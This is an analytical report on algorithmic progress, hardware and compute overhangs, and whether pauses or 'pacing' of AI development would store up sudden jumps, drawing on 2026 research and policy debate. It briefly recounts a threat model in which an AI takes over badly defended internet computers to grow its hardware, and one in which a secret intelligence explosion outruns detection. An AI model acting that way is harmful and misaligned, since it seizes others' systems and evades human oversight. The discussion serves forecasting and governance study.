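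*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains different methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem, n. For example, sorting by comparing every pair of items takes about n² steps, while better methods take about n × log n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps compared with 20 million.

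By this standard, families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. About half barely improved, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a method that was practical for large problems replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. Algorithms improved in rare, large steps, while computer chips got faster smoothly over the same decades.

The size of the problem makes a big difference to the results:

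| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For finding the nearest neighbour of a point, the total gain was 15-fold with a hundred items and about four million-fold with a hundred million. So the same discovery can help some users far more than others, depending on how many items they search.

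The gains users noticed were probably smaller than these figures. The first algorithm in a family was often brute force, which nobody would have run on a million items, so part of the measured progress is over a method that was never in serious use. In sorting, for example, John von Neumann wrote down a fast method, merge sort, in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse independently wrote down a slow one.

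In an online discussion, Christiano similarly suggested that people usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps account for roughly 10% of the progress on problems people care about, and less on the ones they care about most. He measured progress on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. By his estimate, if programs for some task became a million times faster, big jumps would have contributed a factor of about four, and smaller steps the remaining 250,000. The corresponding share in AI Impacts' trends was 16%, counting only large and robust jumps. The two figures are close, but Christiano said his knowledge of the area wasn't deep, and AI Impacts' trends were picked for their jumps.

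There may also be less room for such steps now. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families known by then, and the rate fell in later decades. *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), a conference talk on the same research, adds that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as theory allows.

### A breakthrough with almost no practical effect

One family did improve in October 2026, after decades without a real advance. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and all earlier improvements had saved only factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Computer scientists came to assume that no algorithm could solve the problem in n^c steps for any c below 2. They used this assumption, the 3SUM hypothesis, to argue that many other problems must be hard too.

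*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The result also refutes a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Researchers had spent years proving that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another, usually as evidence that both were hard. Because of those proofs, this one discovery led to faster algorithms for dozens of problems.

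In theory this is a very large step. The exponent had always been 2, so no number of years at the past rate of progress would have produced the gain. In practice it changes almost nothing. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is 1.017, so the new method saves less than 2% of the steps. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the saving reached half. These figures also leave out the constant factors, the fixed multiples in each method's step count, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous" for the new algorithm. On any list that a real computer could store, the old method is almost certainly faster.

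Better exponents followed within weeks:

| Exponent | Speed-up for a million numbers | Speed-up for a billion numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9992 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1.9945 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 1.965 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| about 1.921 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The speed-ups again exclude constant factors. The exponent of 1.9945 comes from *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026). *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.965 in November with a much simpler, randomized method, though Chan and colleagues warn that it may not be very practical either. They also mention a computer-checked result near 1.921 that had been posted on a public leaderboard by 21 October.

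So the break in theory led to a new, faster rate of progress, as many of AI Impacts' discontinuities did. It also drew on older work. The first algorithm adapts matrix multiplication techniques from 1981 and 1982, and specialists already knew the central trick of the simpler method in 2010. Chan and colleagues write that they would not have seriously tried their approach without the earlier, more complicated solution. These techniques had been available for years, which supports Ngo's point that researchers can overlook a powerful idea for a long time. But the improvement in speed still came in stages, and it has not yet helped anyone search a list of numbers in practice.

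### Algorithmic progress in AI

Algorithmic progress in AI models is naturally measured by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same loss. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 published language model results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They also estimated that replacing the best alternative architecture with a transformer gave about the same gain as a sevenfold increase in compute, with a range from 3-fold to 46-fold. That amounts to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, which is large for one idea but far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

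In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues, including Neil Thompson of the algorithm survey, tried to trace the sources of this progress. They started from an estimated total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to halving the compute needed every nine months. Then they removed important innovations from modern small models to measure how much each had helped. Together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

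In experiments that trained models at several sizes, most innovations saved about the same percentage of compute at every scale, but the advantage of the transformer over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, grew as training runs got larger. Extrapolating this pattern to the largest models of 2023 accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to the transformer. The other innovation whose value depended strongly on scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

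The two studies' estimates for the transformer differ largely because Ho and colleagues' model gives it the same advantage at every scale. The weakness of Gundlach's larger figure is that it extends trends from small experiments across a very wide range, since nobody trained an LSTM with anything like the compute of a leading 2023 model. Engineers might also have found ways to improve LSTMs at scale if they had kept working on them. A later estimate by Ho and others, based on scores from many tests instead of loss, gave somewhat faster algorithmic progress than the 2024 study but did not estimate the contribution of individual ideas.

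If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one discovery produced most of the measured progress, but the gain could still have arrived gradually. Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as an old one for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. If the field adopts it when the largest runs use 10¹⁸ operations, the immediate gain is eightfold. At 10²⁴ operations, the gain is 512-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that scale takes about ten years, during which the design seems to become 50% more efficient every year without any further discoveries.

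Someone working only with small models would see much less progress than this. In the public speed contest described in the previous section, for example, all participants trained the same small model. Such a contest favours ideas that help at that scale, and could easily miss one that helps only in runs a thousand times larger.

A sudden jump could happen if researchers overlooked the new design until their largest runs already used 10²⁴ operations. The whole 512-fold gain would then be available at once. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, that gain equals almost seven years of progress.

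## Spare computing power and the hardware overhang

When researchers finally try a long-overlooked idea, they may have far more computing power than it needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines its title term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives.

The argument that an overhang could cause a jump has four steps:

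1. Running an AI with some important ability takes a certain amount of computing power.
2. That much power becomes affordable before anyone knows how to write the software.
3. Hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers search.
4. Whoever finds the software can then run many copies at once, run it much faster, or build a larger version.

The size of the overhang depends on how late the software is. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, then

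number of copies = 2^(years of delay ÷ 2).

A ten-year delay allows 32 copies, and a twenty-year delay allows about 1,000. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be costly and rare.

### Why late software would be more abrupt

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in late 2008. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent more hardware legally. Even if 10,000 times as much hardware made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would benefit from all the extra hardware. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human ancestors, whose brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. He also thought unused speed might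 matter as much as unused machines, since processors of the time took about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. But he conceded a few orders of magnitude more computing power would do little for a stupid algorithm.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg turned the idea into a prediction about timing, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the main obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest machine they can afford is just powerful enough. That leaves little computing power for extra copies, so further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will be far more powerful than necessary by the time the software is ready, so many copies can run almost immediately. An early arrival should therefore be more gradual than a late one. Shulman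 and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

One reason to take the software bottleneck seriously was that hardware had become about a billion times more powerful since 1970, and computer science had 20 times as many people, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Insights and experiments often have to come one after another, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

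Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of an overhang to a wider audience. Bostrom described the speed at which an AI improves as the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. An overhang lowers that difficulty, since using existing hardware is much easier than inventing something. Bostrom thought that if a single missing insight delayed human-level AI for long enough, AI might go from below human level to far above it with almost nothing in between.

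All three versions depend on how much hardware the software needs. If that amount is fixed, a long search builds up a large overhang. But more hardware also lets researchers try more wasteful methods, and they may find one that works long before they find an efficient one. Their first successful system would then use nearly all the computing power they could afford. Deep learning has mostly followed this pattern, with developers training their leading models on very large and expensive clusters.

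### What training leaves behind

Even a system that used every available chip during training leaves room for many copies afterwards, because training costs much more than running. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the basic running cost. Each weight that the network uses contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active weights needs about 2N operations. Training does the same calculation and then has to work out how to change the weights, which takes about 4N more. A training run on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations, and the same cluster could process 3D tokens in the same time by only running the model. The number of copies is

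copies = 3D ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy).

If a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it could then use the model to process 45 trillion tokens in the same time, which is 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run about 104,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The result doesn't depend on the number of weights, which cancels out. Spreading the same training over 200 days would take half as many chips, which could afterwards run half as many copies.

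This overhang appears whenever a developer finishes training, even if nobody was slow to find the software. However, the figure of 104,000 copies is too high for most real work, because it counts only the tokens a copy writes, and copies also use computing power to read. If a copy reads eight tokens for each one it writes, the cluster can support about 12,000 copies. At 25 to one, the ratio Epoch AI uses for a typical coding agent, it can support about 4,000. Storing the results for text that a copy has already read avoids much of this extra computation.

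Memory lowers the figure further. To write each token, the chips have to fetch the weights and the stored context, and they often wait for this data instead of calculating. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, so the 2N rule implies that a rack could process about 11 million tokens a second. After calibrating its estimate against real tests, Epoch AI put the output at about 400,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Reading the input accounts for a factor of nine in this gap, and longer contexts, slow memory and other inefficiencies account for the remaining factor of about three.

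Under the same model, spare hardware is better for running more copies than for making one copy much faster. A rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch all of Kimi's weights, which would limit a single copy to about 1,150 steps a second. Real systems also lose about 5 milliseconds per step to other delays, which lowers the limit to under 200. A small helper model can draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single step, but even then the speed-up is far smaller than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. A larger version of Kimi would need a new training run. Yudkowsky doubted that many small minds could replace one large one, noting that four chimpanzees do not equal a human.

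All of a developer's hardware can run more copies of a model than the cluster used to train it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models accounted for 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. If one final run used 10% of a year's research compute and lasted 100 days, it would occupy about 37% of the research hardware, so all of that hardware could run nearly three times as many copies as the training cluster alone.

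### Whether copying can create a jump

AI Impacts considered a version of this argument in its essay on discontinuities. Finding a design takes more computing power than training one system, which takes more than running it. By the time the search succeeds, there should be enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts replied, as it did for the audio player in the first section, that the copies mostly replace slightly worse software already running on the same machines.

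If a company runs 100,000 copies of one model and replaces them all overnight with a model that does 10% more useful work, its output rises by 10%. Output would have jumped from zero if the hardware had been idle, but a company that already has a model nearly as good has little reason to leave its chips idle.

The reply fails if the new software is itself a large jump. AI Impacts accepted this, writing that if someone developed human-level software immediately, it would probably spread fast because it would be much better than whatever the hardware was doing.

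A modest improvement can also have a large effect if it lets a system complete whole jobs. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step task, slightly more reliable steps raised the chance of finishing from 0.004% to 37%. If 100,000 copies each attempt one such task, the number of finished tasks rises from about 4 to about 37,000 on the same hardware. The jump would be smaller where mistakes are easy to find, because checking and retrying would have made the old copies useful earlier.

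Another exception is software that needs far less computing power than its predecessor. If a new method achieved the same ability with a hundredth of the operations, the company could run 10 million copies instead of 100,000. AI Impacts' reply assumes that each new copy replaces one old copy, but in this case a hundred new copies would replace each old one. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it might not have understood a stronger form of the argument.

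### Modern chess software on a 1994 computer

Chess provides one of the few measurements of how much more an earlier generation's hardware could have done with better software. Michael Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020) tested the chess program Stockfish 8 at the simulated speeds of much older computers. Hippke ran 10,000 matches against slower versions of the same program and against older programs, varying how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a type of processor and a year.

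On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Limited to 68 million instructions a second, it reached 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. A 486 processor from 1994 could run 70 million, so with modern software an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

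Hippke put the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The overhang was smaller on even older machines, because no program can do much with a very slow processor. The experiment kept memory constant, which may have been unrealistic for the oldest computers. Chess programs based on neural networks scaled down less well. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, and some large networks might not run on old machines at all. If powerful AI depends on special chips with plenty of fast memory, most of the world's older computers will not add to its overhang.

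Programmers improved chess software gradually, so the large overhang did not lead to a sudden jump. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one in fast games, which means the required compute halved about every 19 months. Affordable processors became eight times as fast over the same period, which accounted for 30% to 50% of the gain in rating.

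The experiment also leaves out the computing power needed to develop the software. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones on modern computers. A programmer in 1994 had a machine that could have run Stockfish 8, but not the machines used to develop it.

### GPT-3 and affordable computing power

In July 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that language models had a different kind of overhang. GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, but the compute to train it had cost only about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. They could easily afford a training run a hundred times as large, and Jones expected such projects within months.

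This overhang was mainly unspent money. Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A training run a hundred times as large would have taken a whole quarter's sales, and several companies attempting one at once could have exhausted the supply. Jones also listed other possible delays, including the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips.

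The larger runs came, but much more slowly than Jones feared. Nine months later, nobody had announced a run with close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and Jones conceded that the essay had been too alarmist. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers therefore used up the overhang quickly, but over several years and with many models in between. Companies had to be convinced that larger models were worth the money, then obtain chips and build the data centres.

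### How much spare hardware remains

By 2026 leading developers were short of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A large stock of idle chips would have pushed prices down. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another.

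However, most AI chips do not work for the leading developers. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, which compare their calculating speed with that of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that the world had about 16 million of them in operation at the end of 2025, if chips took three months to install. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the largest developers:

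| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

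Together they used about 38% of the total, or about half if installation took six months and only 12 million were running. Most of the rest was doing other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media, running smaller developers' models, and generating images and video. A developer with a much more valuable use could outbid some of these users. Ownership is also concentrated, with five cloud companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

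The possible gain is smaller than Shulman and Sandberg's argument suggests. If OpenAI had taken over all 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its computing power would have grown about ninefold. It had been growing fourfold a year, so even this impossible takeover would have put OpenAI only about 1.6 years ahead of its trend. The classic argument assumes a delay of decades, which would leave a much larger surplus.

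Developers also have little spare computing power of their own. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI. Only about $0.5 billion of the research spending went to the final training runs of released models. In 2025 the split between research and running models was roughly even. If OpenAI had moved all its research hardware to running models, it could have run about twice as many copies.

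The copies could speed up further progress by working as AI researchers, but they would also need hardware for their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company with automated research would use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run the AIs, compared with 35% for experiments and 20% for generating training data.

Existing hardware could still run many copies of a model. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's two newest types of chip, about 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 on short requests, or 500 million a second with 128,000 tokens of input per request. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, that is enough for between 10 million and 400 million copies. But Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size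 grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months in late 2026.

More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of a model after its release. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a budget that pays for 100,000 copies would pay for 900,000 equally capable ones a year later. Competition and lower profit margins may explain part of the fall in price, so the number of copies the same chips can run may grow more slowly. Users also tend to move to better models, which use the hardware that the savings free up.

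Little of the classic overhang therefore remains as idle AI hardware. A sudden gain in efficiency could create a new one. If a method cut the computing power needed to run today's best models a hundredfold, existing chips could run a hundred times as many copies. Ho and colleagues estimated that compute needs for language models were halving every eight months, a rate at which a hundredfold gain would take more than four years. The more AI chips there are, the more copies such a discovery would make possible, even if all the chips were already in use.

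## Whether a pause would store up a jump

A pause in AI development could create a new overhang if chips or algorithms kept improving while the law stopped developers from training better models. Developers could then use all these improvements as soon as the pause ended. Critics of a pause argue that the world would get several years of progress within months and would have less time to adapt than if development had never stopped.

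Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in a February 2023 essay on the company's plans for AGI. He preferred AGI to arrive soon, partly because less spare computing power would have built up by then, so the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would probably be slower. Shulman and Sandberg predicted that an early arrival would be more gradual than a late one, and Altman offered a similar idea as a reason to keep going.

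### What would be waiting

In a simple model, progress is the product of three inputs: the computing power a dollar buys (hardware), the money developers spend on training, and the efficiency of their algorithms. Suppose hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, spending grows 2.4-fold and algorithms improve threefold. The product, often called effective compute, then grows about tenfold a year, or 100-fold in two years. If only hardware improves during a two-year pause, developers return to about twice as much effective compute as they had before. If research on algorithms continues too, they return to about 18 times as much.

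Recent estimates are higher. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, higher spending and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

| What continues during a two-year pause | Gain at the older rates | Gain at recent rates |
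|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 2 | 2 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 18 | 24 |
| Hardware and spending | 11 | 25 |
| All three | 102 | 306 |

The size of the jump therefore depends mainly on what the pause covers. A law that limited only the largest training runs could leave companies free to buy chips and study algorithms, so the gain might approach the one in the bottom row. A ban that also stopped research and new investment would keep the gain near the one in the top row.

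In this model, the jump never puts developers ahead of the old trend. An 18-fold gain is about 1.2 years of progress at the older rates, so the field would still be about nine months behind the trend after the jump. Even if developers caught up completely, the discontinuity would be zero on AI Impacts' measure.

The objection to a pause is therefore about the speed of the change afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much better it is to spread two years of progress over two years than to have none and then all of it at once. It suggests that time is most valuable for safety work when AI is close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A jump at that stage would shorten this period.

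### Why catch-up might be incomplete

AI Impacts describes two extreme outcomes of a pause. In one, developers quickly return to where they would have been without it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. According to the essay, the truth is somewhere in between.

AI progress might not fully catch up after a pause, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same team had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and helping with research. A pause would weaken all of these effects.

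A jump also requires the restrictions to end suddenly. If regulators let the largest training run grow tenfold each year, developers would need two years to use up a 100-fold backlog of compute. But the restrictions could still end suddenly if a court struck down the law or a rival country's breakthrough persuaded politicians to repeal it.

The table also assumes that algorithms improve independently of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead models algorithmic progress as driven by growth in compute, so in its model halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If this is right, a pause that restricted large experiments would slow research on algorithms, and the gains of 18 and 24 would be too high.

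Scarce compute could also make the jump larger. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that developers neglect some ways to make models more efficient because adding chips helps more. A limit on compute would make those methods worth finding. Any that also worked at larger scales would add to the jump when the limit ended.

A narrow pause may delay very little. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed a training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was six weeks, and other research continued. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, such a delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive only two or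 three days later, so developers recover about 95% of the lost time. Lifland thinks this forecast slightly underestimates how much later the capabilities would arrive.

### Whether demand for chips would fall

Chip-makers expand because they expect customers to buy more, so a pause could also slow the growth of hardware. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.4-fold a year. If buyers added the same amount each year as in the last year before the pause, the stock would grow 2.4-fold in two years, instead of nearly twelvefold. If they stopped buying, it would not grow at all.

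Demand for chips would probably stay high if the pause covered only training, because computing power was already scarce in 2026. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, found in May that chip production was becoming the tightest constraint on expansion. Many of the chips that researchers had to give up could therefore serve customers of existing models.

Those chips would be busy during the pause, but they could still contribute to a jump because developers could switch them back to research and training afterwards. Chips that nobody had ordered would be much harder to get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that further scaling requires new data centres and chip factories, which take a long time to build. If a pause stopped that construction, developers could not make up for it quickly.

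### Past technologies that stopped and restarted

If pauses usually stored up jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case that came close, which he describes in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*

The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, then stood until 1947. Significant progress did not resume until 1963. Over the next two years the record rose extremely fast, but it did not quite reach the line Heninger had fitted to the years from 1920 to 1940. Another pause followed. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year soon after the first jet-propelled car.

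Heninger identifies the engine as the important input. While land speed records stood still, engineers kept improving aircraft engines, and car builders could then use the results. A pause can store up improvements in this way only if somebody has another reason to keep improving the input. During a pause in AI training, people who use existing models could provide that reason by paying for better chips.

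But the record is weak evidence about AI. Heninger notes that few people put much effort into land speed, and the catch-up was partial and brief. The lack of other cases is also less reassuring than it looks, because few important technologies have stopped advancing for long while their inputs improved.

In the online discussion of the study, a reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a counterexample. The treaty largely stopped the construction of new battleships, and its limits ended in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. After the United States entered the Second World War, it built warships very quickly, including dozens of aircraft carriers. In one dataset, its navy's total tonnage rises from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

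Heninger looked into the example and found a pattern resembling an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps for the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support ships and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also doubtful that the pause caused the pattern, since a country at war would have built a large fleet anyway. Still, the case shows how a crisis can both end a pause and multiply the effort that follows. The three-input model excludes this by assuming that spending at most returns to its old trend.

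### The case for a very large jump

The argument is most worrying when software pauses for a long time while chips keep accumulating. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes such a pause. The United States and China would agree to stop software progress just before AI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly, often called an intelligence explosion. Both countries would keep adding computing power, partly to study AI safety.

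Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this kind of pause to halting a fire outside a city and then building huge structures of dry wood inside it. Under the plan, software would stop improving in about 2030, while total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast, taking about two weeks instead of a year. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

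Unused algorithms could accumulate too. Under Plan A, researchers may still invent new methods but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once.

Plan A's safeguard is a threat of mutual destruction. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that this would work, because a secret intelligence explosion might finish before anyone detected it. The other side might also hesitate to attack, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return, along with the chip factories and robots that much of its economy depended on.

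How much the build-up matters depends on what would happen without it. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly be fatal anyway, making it faster adds little risk. The extra danger is greatest if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion.

These figures are far more alarming than the first row of the table above. By the same rule, a two-year pause in which only hardware improves would double compute, which would make an explosion about 1.6 times as fast. The extreme result comes from freezing software for years while the stock of chips grows at close to full speed.

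Forethought therefore leans towards the reverse, banning new AI compute and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas persuading countries to destroy valuable data centres would be much harder. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller, more efficient models with unreadable reasoning.

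### Whether steady progress would be safer

The overhang argument also assumes that people can adapt to AI if it improves steadily. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds beyond which a little more ability has much larger effects. The change from apes to humans was gradual, but it was still too fast for other animals to adapt meaningfully.

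They also doubt that keeping all the hardware busy would prevent a jump. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon allow a thousand faster successors to run. A data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become far more efficient. In any case, when training ended, the hardware it had used would be free to run many copies, as the previous section explained.

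Their main objection is that building AI sooner does not help researchers learn how to make it care about the right things. That work has to happen in sequence, and they think it is far from finished. This is a strong reply to anyone who uses overhangs as a reason to hurry. But it does not show that a pause is safe regardless of what happens to chips in the meantime. A government that paused to give safety research more time would still have to prevent a jump when the pause ended.

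Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman's excuse was hollow, because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That buildout is evidence of how much weight Altman gave the argument, but it doesn't bear on whether the argument is correct. If developers use new chips as soon as they get them, the chips create no overhang at the time, but the buildout means any later pause would start with a larger stock of chips and a larger industry to supply more.

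### The pacing debate of 2026

By the summer of 2026, leaders of the AI companies were calling for slower development. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording, and Altman told reporters that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials.

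In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global coordination. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. Also in September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter calling on the companies to agree on a common pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

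Supporters of pacing usually distinguish it from a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, and describes pacing as choosing how fast to go. Amodei also rejects a pause. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its successors. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

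Most of these proposals limit how developers use their chips, not how many they have:

| Proposal | What it would slow | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November | Use of new models to improve later ones | No limit for American companies |
| AI Futures Project, August | Training, compute for research, or use of AI in research | No limit |
| Larsen and Dean, November | Compute for making models more capable | No limit |
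| Plan A | Software, from about 2030 | Joint control, but rapid growth at first |
| Forethought's alternative | Growth in hardware, with software improving slowly | Ban on new compute and chip factories |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap on the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this work before the cap. If the cap ended and the company returned to 64% overnight, its research compute would rise more than fourfold, even if it had bought no new chips.

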